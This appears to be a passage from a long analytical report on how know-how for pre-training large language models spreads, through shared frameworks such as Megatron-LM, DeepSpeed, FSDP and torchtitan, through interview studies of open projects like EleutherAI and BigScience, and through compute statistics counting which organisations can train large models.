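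These groups took different things from the code. BLOOM's model card, which *Stronger Together* (2023) reproduces, describes the model as "Modified from Megatron-LM GPT2" and lists the changes, including a different way of representing word order. Such changes are better evidence of understanding than the fork itself, because whoever made them had to find the right place in the code and work out what else depended on it.

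Meta's engineers combined Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism with their own sharding code. They also copied numbers. Zhang and colleagues drew OPT-175B's starting parameters from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.006, and refer readers to an example script in Nvidia's repository. The number alone doesn't tell a reader what to use for a model of another size. For most layers of GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI used a published formula that depends on the width h:

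standard deviation = √(2/(5h))

At OPT-175B's width of 12,288, the formula gives 0.0057, almost the same as the script's 0.006. A team that had seen only the script would have had no reason to change that value for a narrower model.

The Apertus team also adapted Megatron-LM. *Apertus* acknowledges Hugging Face's research team and Stella Biderman, a lead author of GPT-NeoX-20B, so the Swiss group had contact with people from earlier open projects. The paper doesn't specify their contributions, which could have ranged from advice on data to comments on a draft.

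### DeepSpeed

Microsoft released DeepSpeed in February 2020, five months after Nvidia released Megatron-LM. The library, announced in *ZeRO & DeepSpeed*, contained only the first stage of ZeRO, which divides the optimiser's state among GPUs. Microsoft had already combined DeepSpeed with Megatron-LM to train Turing-NLG, a 17-billion-parameter model.

Neither company's code could have trained that model alone. Megatron-LM would have had to split each layer among 16 GPUs, but the model had 28 attention heads, which don't divide evenly by 16. With the optimiser's state spread over more GPUs, it was enough to split each layer among four, with seven heads on each.

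EleutherAI also needed both tools. Black and colleagues split each copy of GPT-NeoX-20B among the eight GPUs of a server, with two GPUs per layer and four pipeline stages. Each GPU therefore held 2.5 billion parameters. At 16 bytes each, those take up 40 GB, the entire memory of the GPU. Dividing the optimiser's state among the 12 copies of the model reduced this to

2.5 billion × (4 + 12/12) bytes = 12.5 GB

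and left room for activations.

The paper's acknowledgements list CoreWeave, which provided the GPUs, but not Nvidia or Microsoft, whose developers helped BigScience directly. This is weak evidence that EleutherAI worked without such help, since people don't thank everyone who answers a question. If EleutherAI did work without it, its run is a counterexample to Collins's finding that no laboratory built the laser from written sources alone. The volunteers had working source code as well as papers, and could run it to see what it did.

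DeepSpeed spread partly by becoming an option inside other software. Its website lists integrations with Hugging Face's libraries, Lightning and MosaicML. People who turn it on through these integrations may never read its code, and they don't fork it, so they don't appear in fork counts.

### From FairScale to torchtitan

Meta's engineers wrote their own version of ZeRO in FairScale, their library for large models. FairScale's guide *Efficient Memory management* explains that the library implements all three ZeRO algorithms, the third under the name FSDP. Facebook (2021), as Meta was then called, credited Microsoft with popularising the method. When PyTorch added FSDP, it announced that the new code "heavily borrows" from FairScale and thanked the DeepSpeed team. Without these statements, an outsider might have thought Meta had invented the method independently, since its code wasn't a fork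 of Microsoft's.

*PyTorch FSDP* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for building the method into PyTorch. Some existing tools worked only with particular model designs. Others depended on PyTorch's internal interfaces, so an update to PyTorch could break them.

Inside Meta, people moved along with the code. Myle Ott, Sam Shleifer and Anjali Sridhar, three of the eight FairScale developers whom PyTorch thanks, also co-wrote the OPT paper. Andrew Gu, Less Wright and Chien-Chin Huang worked on both the FSDP paper and *TorchTitan*. The code's history doesn't show what these teams learned from the repository and what they learned from the colleague who had written it.

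InfoQ, a news site for software developers, reported that Microsoft also released ZeRO-2 (InfoQ, 2020) and ZeRO-Infinity, which can keep part of the model's state outside GPU memory (InfoQ, 2021).

| Date | Release | Built on | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Megatron-LM (Nvidia) | PyTorch | Splitting layers with a few inserted operations |
| February 2020 | DeepSpeed (Microsoft) | PyTorch, and Megatron-LM for Turing-NLG | Dividing the optimiser's state |
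| 2020 | ZeRO-2 (Microsoft) | DeepSpeed | Dividing gradients as well |
| Early 2021 | FSDP in FairScale (Meta) | The ZeRO method | Dividing all state, with an interface like PyTorch's ordinary data parallelism |
| April 2021 | Extended Megatron-LM (Nvidia) | Megatron-LM | Interleaved pipeline stages and fused operations |
| 2021 | ZeRO-Infinity (Microsoft) | DeepSpeed | Use of ordinary memory and solid-state drives |
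| March 2022 | FSDP in PyTorch 1.11 | FairScale | Sharding without a separate library, as a prototype |
| 2023 | FSDP in PyTorch 2.0 | The 2022 prototype | A more mature version, still labelled beta |
| October 2024 | torchtitan paper (Meta) | PyTorch, with a rewritten FSDP | Sharding combined with tensor and pipeline parallelism |

The original FSDP joined the parameters of several layers into one long list before dividing it. This prevented other code from treating a particular parameter differently, for example by storing it in 8 bits. The rewritten version, FSDP2, divides each parameter separately, which makes it easier to combine with tensor parallelism. Meta's engineers had combined FSDP and tensor parallelism in their own code for OPT-175B in 2021, and three years later a torchtitan user could do so by changing two settings.

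Hybrid sharding, one of torchtitan's options, came from a different field. It keeps a complete copy of the model in each group of GPUs, and Upstage used it to recover its lost speed on 60 servers. *TorchTitan* credits the method to a 2022 paper on predicting what people will click on.

### What a framework contains

A training framework includes decisions that its users would otherwise have to make and test themselves, such as how to divide a model. Torchtitan's developers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for 3,000 steps with several combinations of parallelism and compared the loss curves with one from sharding alone. A user who picks one of these combinations therefore has some evidence that it works.

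Number formats are another such decision. By default, torchtitan does most arithmetic in BF16 but sums gradients and updates parameters in 32 bits. BigScience needed a new optimiser from Microsoft before it could train BLOOM this way.

A framework also has a format for checkpoints. If each GPU saves only its own part of the model, saving is fast, but the files can only be loaded on the same arrangement of GPUs. Gathering the whole model first avoids this but takes a lot of communication. Torchtitan uses a PyTorch format that records where each part belongs in the full model, so a run can resume on a different number of GPUs, such as when a team loses a few servers for a week.

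Hugging Face lost a trillion tokens of SmolLM3's training because its own framework gave the same random seed to both GPUs sharing a layer. Megatron-LM's 2019 paper had an appendix on handling random numbers in models split across GPUs, and torchtitan's developers wrote its start-up code to handle seeds correctly. Using either framework might have prevented the error, but Hugging Face would have had to give up software its engineers knew well.

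Readers can also use released code to check the paper that describes it. Black and colleagues give GPT-NeoX-20B's learning rate as 0.97 × 10⁻⁵ and say they chose a value between the rates of two GPT-3 models. But the lower of those rates was 0.6 × 10⁻⁴, so the exponent in the paper is evidently a typo for 10⁻⁴. Anyone who copied the number from the paper would train at a tenth of the intended rate.

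### What it leaves out

Facebook's 2021 announcement of FSDP lists the work left to its users. They had to decide how to group layers, make sure every GPU started with identical parameters, find out which parts of the model needed 32-bit arithmetic, and balance memory use against recomputation. The announcement describes saving and loading a large model as "by no means trivial". Later versions automated much of this work, but people still have to choose the data and decide whether to wait out a loss spike.

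Two people who knew the early tools disagreed about how much they helped. A Brown University graduate student who had replicated GPT-2 told the researcher Toby Shevlane that, with Megatron's code and enough money, a high-school student could do it. Sid Black, a lead author on the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, found Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed frustrating and time-consuming to use and extend, but was glad to have them and called Megatron-LM "really fast".

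Black and the graduate student were describing different jobs. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and a standard design, so the hypothetical student could run Nvidia's code almost unchanged. Black's team combined two companies' code, changed the model's design and trained it on 12 servers. The graduate student had also replicated GPT-2 and may have forgotten what a beginner finds hard. Black's account is the better guide for anyone planning a new kind of model.

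Torchtitan's developers tried to make it easier to extend. By their count, its core has 7,000 lines of code, compared with 93,000 for Megatron-LM and 94,000 for DeepSpeed. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because much of the difficult code torchtitan relies on is in PyTorch and isn't counted. Megatron-LM also supported mixture-of-experts models at the time, while torchtitan's support was unfinished. But someone who wants to change torchtitan's training loop still has much less code to read.

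### AuroraGPT's change of framework

The AuroraGPT project at Argonne National Laboratory moved from one line of software to the other. *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's first model, which had 2 billion parameters. It was trained on 3,072 Intel GPUs with Megatron-DeepSpeed, which combines Nvidia's and Microsoft's code. When the project began, Megatron-DeepSpeed was the only framework that could pre-train language models at scale on Intel's chips with the kinds of parallelism the team needed. PyTorch's original FSDP had gaps on those chips, and torchtitan was an untested research project.

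By early 2026, maintaining Argonne's own fork of Megatron-DeepSpeed took more work than switching. The team's stated reasons were that nobody was actively maintaining the combined framework, that it did not support mixture-of-experts models, and that it was hard to extend and debug. DeepSpeed itself was still active, and its package page lists news up to March 2026.

The team checked the new framework in three ways:

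1. They trained the 2-billion-parameter model with torchtitan on the same number of servers and compared the loss after equal numbers of tokens. The gap was about 0.02, which they consider normal variation between runs.
2. They compared the models' scores on four standard tests as training progressed.
3. After every update to torchtitan, they run 50 steps in a mode where the results must match the previous version's to the last bit. If they don't, the engineers search the update for the change responsible.

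An exact match is a realistic standard only between versions of the same software. Two frameworks may add numbers in a different order, so the team had to accept similar curves when it switched frameworks.

Similar curves can mislead, as the team found when it configured torchtitan to keep its main copy of the parameters in BF16 instead of 32 bits. The loss looked reasonable, but for over 17,000 steps the model scored about 27%, no better than guessing, on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test. Parameters in the normalisation layers start at 1, and the next number above 1 in BF16 is about 1.008, so updates of 0.000016 were lost to rounding and these parameters never changed.

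Foreman and colleagues think the other parameters were unaffected because they start around 0.02, where BF16 numbers are closer together. But the gap there is still about 0.00012, so many of those updates were probably lost too. In a 20-billion-parameter model, restoring the 32-bit copy raised the score from 27% to 44% within 800 steps, although that run also used twice as many servers. Torchtitan's default setting would have prevented the problem, but the team changed it, an example of using a framework without fully understanding it.

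Following torchtitan's frequent updates has its own cost, which the team calls the "fork tax". An update in April 2026 made the first loss of a run appear as 1.07. The model has a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens, so before it has learned anything its loss should be close to

ln(256,128) ≈ 12.45

The software had divided the reported loss by 12, the number of data-parallel groups. Training was correct, and the later loss curve would have looked plausible, but the exact comparison exposed the error immediately. The team reported it to torchtitan's developers, who thus also learned from the fork.

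Intel's communication library ignored the time-out that should end a hung job, so the team wrote a program that kills any job that prints nothing for a set time. In May 2026 the program recovered a run that had printed nothing for half an hour. Foreman and colleagues expect this kind of recovery to work elsewhere, but they found that compiler and network settings did not transfer between machines and had to be retuned for each combination of model, hardware and software version.

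### Borrowing that leaves little trace

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, released parts of its infrastructure code in February 2025, including DeepEP, a library for sending tokens to the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. *The Endgame of FSDP Communication* (2026), a paper on faster sharding, cites DeepEP. A citation is weaker evidence of use than a fork, since researchers also cite software they have only read about.

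A framework's support for a method is also weak evidence that the method has spread. In October 2025, DeepSpeed's developers presented support for Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each matrix of parameters as a whole. Anyone using DeepSpeed could then try Muon by changing their configuration. When Argonne's team tested it on Aurora, training diverged at 80 billion parameters. The team lists as an open question whether the method or the number format caused the divergence.

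Ideas can also spread without any code, in ways that a search for forks would miss. Black and colleagues computed GPT-NeoX-20B's attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel, which halves the number of times results must be summed across GPUs. They took the idea from GPT-J, whose training code used JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch. The change had raised GPT-J's speed by 15%. ByteDance used the same arrangement in MegaScale.

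Closed laboratories are the largest gap in this evidence. Outsiders know that ByteDance built MegaScale on Megatron-LM only because the company published a paper about it. OpenAI never released the software that trained GPT-3, and outsiders cannot tell whether the code for Astra contains anything from Nvidia's or Meta's repositories. The public record therefore shows open projects borrowing from one another and from companies, but it can miss companies borrowing from open projects.

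### Why companies give the tools away

Companies rarely state their commercial motives in launch announcements, so the best evidence of those motives is what each company sells. Nvidia sells GPUs, and a customer who can't make a thousand of them work together has no reason to buy that many. Microsoft rents out computing power and describes DeepSpeed as part of a wider programme called AI at Scale. It also needed DeepSpeed for its own models.

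Nvidia's competitors want frameworks that run on chips other than Nvidia's. According to PyTorch, Microsoft gave DeepSpeed to the Linux Foundation in January 2025. Four months later the project joined the PyTorch Foundation (2025), which promised "reducing vendor lock-in". AMD praised the foundation's neutrality, and Huawei described itself as a significant contributor to DeepSpeed and PyTorch. Intel supported the AuroraGPT team throughout the project and got a public demonstration that Intel GPUs could train a language model. Nvidia also endorsed the foundation's expansion, so support didn't come only from its competitors.

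Meta has less to sell to people who train models, but outsiders test its code for free. Facebook's FSDP announcement invited code from outsiders, and *TorchTitan* thanks two IBM researchers for trying the framework as a production platform. Argonne's bug report is another example. Public projects have a simpler motive. *BLOOM* (2022) expresses the hope that an account of the work will help others organise similar collaborations.

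These companies shared their code but not their GPUs or staff. In its announcement of DeepSpeed, Microsoft promised large-scale training with "just a few lines of code changes" and said at the end that the team was hiring.

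## What interviews and surveys show about people and communities

A repository can show which code a team used, but researchers have to ask the people involved whether the team was short of people or machines, and whom it called when a job froze. Researchers have done this in some depth in two studies. One was written by someone who wanted to slow the spread of large models, and the other by people who wanted to encourage open development, so the points on which they agree deserve some weight.

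### What held back the builders of models like GPT-3

For Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier interviewed or emailed about 30 people. About 17 had experience developing large language models, and the others worked on AI governance. Cottier combined their answers with public documents to write case studies of nine models, including GPT-3.

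Meta's OPT-175B, the first published successful replication of GPT-3, came 23 months after the original. Cottier concluded that limited access to computing power was the biggest obstacle to such projects, followed by the difficulty of finding people with the right machine-learning and engineering skills. Data and ideas were lesser obstacles, because data cost far less to collect and most of the ideas were public. Cottier thought that publicity about what GPT-3 could do had done the most to make projects easier or more likely, followed by donated computing power and then open tools for large-scale training.

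This ranking does not apply to the richest laboratories. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips. In Cottier's view, they lacked the insight that larger language models would be so useful and improve so predictably. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper appeared.

The study also estimates what the original and its replication took. The ranges are those in which Cottier was 90% confident.

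| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including trials and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Newer chips explain much of the sevenfold drop in the cost of the final run, since the A100 can be up to six times as efficient as the chip used for GPT-3. The $6 million total for OPT-175B is close to the $5.4 million cost of three months of Meta's GPUs at the price in its logbook. The two figures may not be independent, because Cottier also had access to the logbook.

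One of Cottier's arguments for ranking computing power first is that an average project spent about 16 times as much on it as on salaries. This is weak evidence, because a project can stall when it lacks one engineer whose salary would be a tiny part of the budget, and the estimate leaves out the cost of finding and hiring that person.

A survey of more than 400 AI researchers, published in 2023 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, produced a different ranking. More of them named talent than computing power as a limit on which projects they could pursue. Both results may be right, because most AI researchers never train a model the size of GPT-3, and those whose experiments fit on a few GPUs have little need for a thousand. Cottier's interviews are a better guide to large runs than the survey, which better reflects AI research in general.

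### Paying for inexperience

Money and skill can partly replace each other. An experienced team gets more speed out of each GPU and needs fewer trials before the run that counts. The computing bill for a project is

cost = GPU-hours in the final run × price per GPU-hour × (all computing ÷ computing in the final run)

In a worked example based on OPT-175B, the final run needed 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP without recomputation, and the price in Meta's logbook works out to $2.44 per GPU-hour. The utilisation and the amount of trial and error are assumptions.

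| | Experienced team | Less experienced team |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 50% | 30% |
| GPU-hours in the final run | 561,000 | 935,000 |
| All computing, as a multiple of the final run | 2 | 5 |
| Cost | $2.7 million | $11.4 million |

The less experienced team pays nearly $9 million more for the same model. Cottier's own estimates are similar. A group with about $2 million for computing in 2022 would have needed skill and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. If it had about $10 million, it could have managed with about four people who together had two years of full-time experience training models with at least a billion parameters.

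Four such people are not many, but a group with none would not have got in at either price. Utilisation is also an imperfect measure of skill. Apertus reached only 33%, partly because the supercomputer's electrical power was limited.

### The diffusion cascade

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's parameters or its training software, yet other groups built similar models. Cottier explains this as a "diffusion cascade", in which other groups publish datasets, smaller models, software and details of method that help in building the closed model. Each release fills a gap for the next group, which may publish something in turn, until someone can build the whole model without access to the original.

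GPT-NeoX-20B is a good example, because EleutherAI took settings from the GPT-3 paper and software from Nvidia and Microsoft. Cottier estimates how much such releases saved, or how much their absence cost:

| What other groups had or had not published | Estimated effect | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's settings | Saved EleutherAI one month | 0 to 3 months |
| Complete open training code, missing | Delayed EleutherAI by two months | 1 to 6 months |
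| Complete open training code, missing | Delayed Meta by two weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Large datasets and the code to prepare them, missing | Delayed EleutherAI by four weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

Meta and EleutherAI lacked the same code, but this delayed Meta less, probably because it had more engineers to write its own. Public code therefore helps the smallest groups most.

These estimates are one researcher's best guesses, but they are small compared with the wait for hardware. EleutherAI's history of its first year says that the cloud company CoreWeave promised GPUs on 2 January 2021. A global chip shortage then halted the project, and the training run became widely known only in November. Missing code can't explain most of those ten months. The volunteers wrote software during part of the wait, so the delays overlapped and can't simply be added together.

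### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

Cottier classes EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX project as an attempt to replicate GPT-3 that had not succeeded. EleutherAI was the best-known independent group to try. As far as Cottier could tell, the only developers of models like GPT-3 up to 2022 were AI companies with more than $10 million, sometimes working with universities or governments. If EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters partly by choice, its case doesn't prove that an independent group could not have gone further.

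The group's own accounts partly support that objection. When CoreWeave joined the project, Stella Biderman told members that they had the resources to train a GPT-3. In a later history, EleutherAI says it trained large models so that researchers could work with something like GPT-3. By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B was only in a three-way tie for sixth place among freely available models, and the largest was as big as GPT-3. The group could leave model building to others and study how models work, which it says had always been the plan.

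But the same history reports that after the release of GPT-NeoX-20B, several leaders left for other employers, activity fell, and members sometimes wondered whether EleutherAI was over. Connor Leahy, one of the founders, had found it hard to get unpaid people to do boring work, and a large training run involves a lot of it. In mid-2022 EleutherAI might not have been able to keep a larger run going even with the GPUs. EleutherAI also wrote this history itself, which gave it a motive to present a retreat as a plan. Its decision to stop is therefore only weak evidence, in either direction, about whether independent groups could carry out large runs.

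Cottier's pattern did not last. Two Swiss universities and a national computing centre trained Apertus with about 20 times as much computing as OPT-175B used, though engineers from HPE and Nvidia helped them repair the machine.

### Who can join before a model is released

For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open projects, usually for 30 to 60 minutes. They began with the most downloaded models on Hugging Face's website, noticed that community projects were missing, and added some they already knew. The projects ranged from Meta's Llama to Masakhane, a volunteer network for African languages.

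Outsiders found it easy to contribute after a model's release, when they could adapt it, test it or report faults without asking anyone. Few of them took part in pre-training. A developer at SpeakLeash, a foundation that builds Polish models, said that an internal team did most of the training because Poland had few other experts at that level. The developer also thought that involving 300 people would be inefficient. This is plausible because a training run is harder to divide among hundreds of people than a task like translating test questions. A change to one setting, such as the learning rate, can affect everyone else's work.

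Joining a project late is also hard. A developer at Ai2, a non-profit research institute, explained that partners have to agree on their part before work starts, because later additions would change the experiments. The developer also called pre-training and post-training methods "a very closely guarded secret", but said that informal chats were fairly easy to arrange. Some know-how therefore passes between laboratories in conversations that are not made public.

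### Software that few people can improve

A developer at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence told Linåker and colleagues that no team could now write training code from scratch. Many teams can use the public frameworks, but few outsiders improve them. Two volunteers added support for mixture-of-experts models to EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX software, but EleutherAI's interviewee described such contributions as rare. Few people have the skill, and the work is enormous for anyone who does not need the result. Companies contribute when they need the result themselves. Intel and AMD helped make the software run well on their chips, and the company SynthLabs contributed an extension it had written for its own use.

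Hugging Face used an Nvidia framework before it wrote Nanotron. Nanotron's developer said the company switched because it wanted more flexibility and in-house knowledge of large-scale pre-training. Writing a framework is an expensive way to learn, and Hugging Face later lost a trillion tokens of SmolLM3's training to an error in Nanotron's code. But its engineers found the error within a day of noticing the poor results. A team that had only installed someone else's framework might have needed longer.

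Ai2's developer gave an example of how publishing a failure can help get it fixed. Ai2 had found an error in how PyTorch shuffled numbers and reported it to PyTorch's developers. Another group, Answer.AI, found the same error and described it in a paper, and the interviewee remembered the fix following in about 48 hours. The interviewee was also grateful for the OPT and BLOOM logs, from which Ai2 had learned "everything that can go wrong during pre-training". This is direct testimony that a later team used the logs, but it doesn't show which mistakes they prevented.

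### Who supplies the computing

None of the independent projects could simply buy the GPUs it needed. According to Linåker and colleagues, BigScience began when an administrator of the Jean Zay supercomputer invited Hugging Face to stress-test the machine. Poland's Cyfronet centre was building a new supercomputer and approached SpeakLeash because it needed to run benchmarks anyway and could train a language model at the same time. Google gave computing time to the National Library of Norway on condition that the research was open and the library published it. Google, Amazon and Nvidia also lent engineers to AI Singapore, a national research programme, to set up training on their hardware.

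The supplier often wants someone to test a machine, and the project wants time on it. Sharing the machine helps both, but it puts newcomers on hardware whose faults nobody has found yet. EleutherAI faced this with the cluster that CoreWeave built for it. Its members had never used InfiniBand, the fast network that joined the servers, and they needed two weeks of trial and error to get a working set-up. New engineers at a company with an established cluster would have avoided that work, but they would also have missed the practice.

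Donated time also has limits. A Masakhane member called Canada's shared academic computing "good enough" for university projects, but not for models on the scale of Llama. The German project OpenGPT-X trained a 7-billion-parameter model with 800,000 GPU-hours of public computing, about three-quarters of BLOOM's total. Access depended on a grant that defined each partner's role in advance.

### How far to trust the interviews

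Linåker and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their method. They chose successful, well-known projects, and their interviewees spoke from memory and had reason to present their own openness in a good light. The researchers checked answers against online sources where they could. They also sent the results back to the interviewees, which is a better way to correct misquotations than self-flattering recollections.

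They also interviewed only developers, not people who had tried to join a project and failed, who might give a different reason for staying out than "technical complexity". One of the four authors works at Hugging Face, whose models are in the sample. Nearly all the interviewees had chosen to release models, so the study can't show how knowledge spreads inside OpenAI or between closed laboratories.

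Cottier leaned the other way, arguing that the spread of AI methods can be dangerous and advising developers not to release large new datasets. The study's sample was also small, and many of its estimates are uncertain by a factor of ten. Still, both studies found that computing power and specialised skill were critical obstacles. Despite their leanings, the study that favoured openness did not play down the need for skill, and Cottier's did not exaggerate how much public code helps.

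### Three ways to organise a community

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a server on Discord, a chat service, for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. Anyone could watch the researchers work and talk to them. Its members learned partly from mistakes that no formula would have predicted. They had not set aside enough storage for every checkpoint of GPT-NeoX-20B, so they decided to move old ones elsewhere by hand. By EleutherAI's account, they forgot more than once, and the run crashed each time.

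EleutherAI now has 15 staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. It still does most of its work on the public server and runs a mentored research programme every summer, but it asks people who want to learn about AI research to mainly observe. Beginners can watch experts, including some from closed companies, discuss a problem, but they cannot count on anyone's time. Volunteers lead other projects, but the core team keeps control of the training software because dozens of organisations depend on it.

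BigScience recruited far more widely. It sent 200 to 300 personal invitations, then opened the project to everyone, and more than 1,000 people from over 250 organisations took part. They divided into working groups on subjects such as data, model design and hardware. Between 12 and 45 Hugging Face employees worked on the project full-time. Linåker and colleagues report that only these employees dealt with the administrators of the supercomputer, Jean Zay, and that the company's chief scientific officer had the final say. Volunteers could learn a lot about building a language model, but very few can have learned how to keep a failing job running on Jean Zay. EleutherAI's interviewee, a competitor, thought that BigScience's committees had been slow and had produced compromises instead of decisions, though BigScience did finish its model on schedule.

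Marin, which calls itself an open lab, conducts its research the way programmers develop open-source software. Members propose changes publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub and others review them, so the whole process is visible from the first day. Teams usually publish a run diary after they know how the run ended, but readers can follow Marin's decisions before anyone knows whether they were right. That should make it harder to leave out failures, and it lets newcomers guess an outcome and then check their guess. Linåker and colleagues recommend the approach, but Marin emerged too late for them to interview its members, so they offer no evidence of how much newcomers learn from it.

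Material that is offered openly may go unused. EleutherAI promised to share its partly trained checkpoints of GPT-NeoX-20B with anyone who asked, but about a year later it had received no serious requests.

### A course in large runs

Argonne National Laboratory teaches the subject more formally, in a two-week summer course on supercomputing. Graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and computational scientists can apply, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Applications now open for 2026 Argonne Training Program on Extreme-Scale Computing*. Argonne National Laboratory's *ALCF ATPESC 2026* (2025) describes the course as free, with access to some of the world's most powerful machines. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Next generation of exascale computing experts inspired by speakers, hands-on learning* reports that more than 900 people have attended since 2013,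 which is about 70 a year.

The pre-training session took up only 90 minutes of the 2026 course, but by then students had spent days on GPUs, network communication and debugging. Foreman, who taught the session, assumed that they knew supercomputers but might be new to language models, which is the reverse of many AI researchers' background.

The session consisted mostly of lessons from Argonne's own runs. For example, a process starting PyTorch has to open thousands of small files, which takes seconds on a laptop. When 50,000 processes do this at once on a shared file system, they overwhelm the part that tracks files, and the GPUs sit idle for minutes before the first training step. Foreman's remedy is to copy the software to a few servers, which then copy it to others, and so on, with each server sending at most eight copies at a time. In Argonne's measurements, the software reached 4,096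 servers in about 12 and a half minutes, whereas copying it file by file had taken one to two hours for any run on more than 256 servers.

Another lesson came from a failed attempt to train an 80-billion-parameter model. The team had run short trials with several optimisers to find a suitable learning rate. The optimiser that looked safest in the trials failed first, at step 5 of the real run, and another failed at step 14 after using about 6,100 server-hours. Foreman now warns that a good result in such a trial does not guarantee a stable run. An instructor who had only read about learning rates would probably have recommended the trial without the warning.

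Foreman also taught from the OPT and BLOOM records, but one slide seems to differ from the source. It lists "frequent loss spikes" as BLOOM's main trouble, while BigScience's own notes record the persistent spikes in the abandoned 104-billion-parameter trial. A student who relied on the slide would miss the most useful lesson, that the engineers changed the number format and the model's shape before the real BLOOM run.

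Students could start a small training job with a few lines of code that work on several American supercomputers. This gives them practice in starting a run, but the course is too short for them to practice keeping one going for weeks.

### The laser builders and their successors

Harry Collins found that laboratories copying a new laser succeeded only after contact with someone who had already built one. Many of the large open runs fit this pattern. BigScience had help from the developers of Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, and the Swiss team thanked Hugging Face's researchers and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI.

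EleutherAI is the most likely exception, but not a clear one, because its members had already trained smaller models on Google's chips and people from closed companies answered questions on their server. Nobody recorded whether a remark in a chat saved the GPT-NeoX run. The server also makes Collins's idea of contact harder to apply, because a student at home can now question someone who has trained a large model, while a physicist in the early 1970s who wanted to see a working laser usually had to visit one.

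The open runs are also a poor test of Collins's claim. Collins followed laboratories that failed as well as those that succeeded, but a team that tried to train a large model using only public code and diaries, and gave up, would probably never write a report. Without such cases, nobody can tell whether personal contact made the difference or whether every team that gets a thousand GPUs also has such contacts.

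Code weakens the comparison with lasers. A laser builder could follow a circuit diagram and still put a wire in the wrong place without knowing that its position mattered. A framework that sets random seeds correctly does so for every user, including those who have never thought about seeds. Collins's strict conclusion, that written sources are never enough, is therefore hard to defend for a standard model on well-tested hardware. It seems more accurate for a new chip or an unusual model, where the software does not yet include the solution and an engineer has to ask someone.

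Staff moves suggest that employers also value know-how that isn't in the code. Ben Wang and Leo Gao left EleutherAI for OpenAI, Leahy founded Conjecture, an AI safety company, and Stability AI hired most of the members who had worked on text-to-image models. Biderman came to think that EleutherAI could not easily keep people while teaching them "skills that pay hundreds of thousands of dollars per year" and asking them to work for nothing. Linåker and colleagues learned from their interviews that participants in BigScience took code and techniques with them to the companies Mistral and Cohere.

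These moves show that know-how passes from open communities to closed companies as well as the other way, but they are an imprecise measure of tacit knowledge. OpenAI hired Gao to continue research on AI alignment, not to restart failed jobs, and a company may hire from an open project simply because it can see the quality of a candidate's work. BigScience also brought EleutherAI new collaborators, including Hailey Schoelkopf, who later helped complete a series of small models for studying how training works.

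### Coding agents

If experience is the scarce resource, AI agents could change who has it. An agent can search the OPT logbook and BigScience's notes in moments, while a newcomer with a stalled job may not know which page to look for. *Plumbline* and *No Second Run* describe agents that found real faults in training jobs, but experienced teams had built the tools and collected the measurements the agents used.

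Argonne National Laboratory was already teaching its students to work with AI agents in August 2026. Its *2026 Agenda* sets aside three and a half hours for "vibe coding", in which a programmer describes a task in words and an AI system writes the code. Pre-training gets less than half that time. The sessions covered long-running tasks and agents that keep working on a supercomputer without constant instructions, and one case study kept a human in the loop. The agenda is evidence that supercomputing experts consider agents worth learning to use. Testing whether agents can replace experience in a large run would require giving an inexperienced team agents and a thousand GPUs for two months, which would cost about $3.6 million at the price in Meta's logbook.

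## What model and compute statistics show about who can train

Researchers have interviewed only a few dozen builders of large models, but public databases cover hundreds of models and most of the large developers. These databases record how much computing each model took and how well it scored, but not how its makers learned to train it. Outsiders can use this data to roughly count the groups that can train a competent large model and the much smaller number that can train at frontier scale.

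### Counting the developers

A reasonable threshold for a competent large model is 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, about three times what OPT-175B used, though any threshold is arbitrary. The table counts organisations with at least one model above 10²⁴ FLOP, and those with at least one above 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of what GPT-4 used. The estimates come from Epoch AI's May 2026 comparison of open and closed models, plus a few older models from its October 2025 comparison.

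| Country | 10²⁴ FLOP or more | 10²⁵ FLOP or more |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 6: Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | 4: Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI |
| China | 5: 01.AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | 1: Alibaba |
| France | 1: Mistral AI | 1: Mistral AI |
| Total | 12 | 6 |

All twelve are companies, though Tsinghua University is jointly credited with some of Z.ai's models. Upstage in South Korea is a thirteenth, since its Solar Open model took about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of six. At least two public groups also belong on the list. The Swiss institutions behind Apertus used 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train it. Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon-180B, which has 180 billion parameters, on 3.5 trillion tokens, or about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of six.

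These counts are minimums, because Epoch AI has no estimates for most recent closed models. Google almost certainly belongs in the last column. Tencent, Xiaomi and MiniMax are also missing, although Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) lists them with DeepSeek and Z.ai as the makers of the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The counts also include groups that may no longer be able to train such a model again. Inflection AI, for example, lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024.

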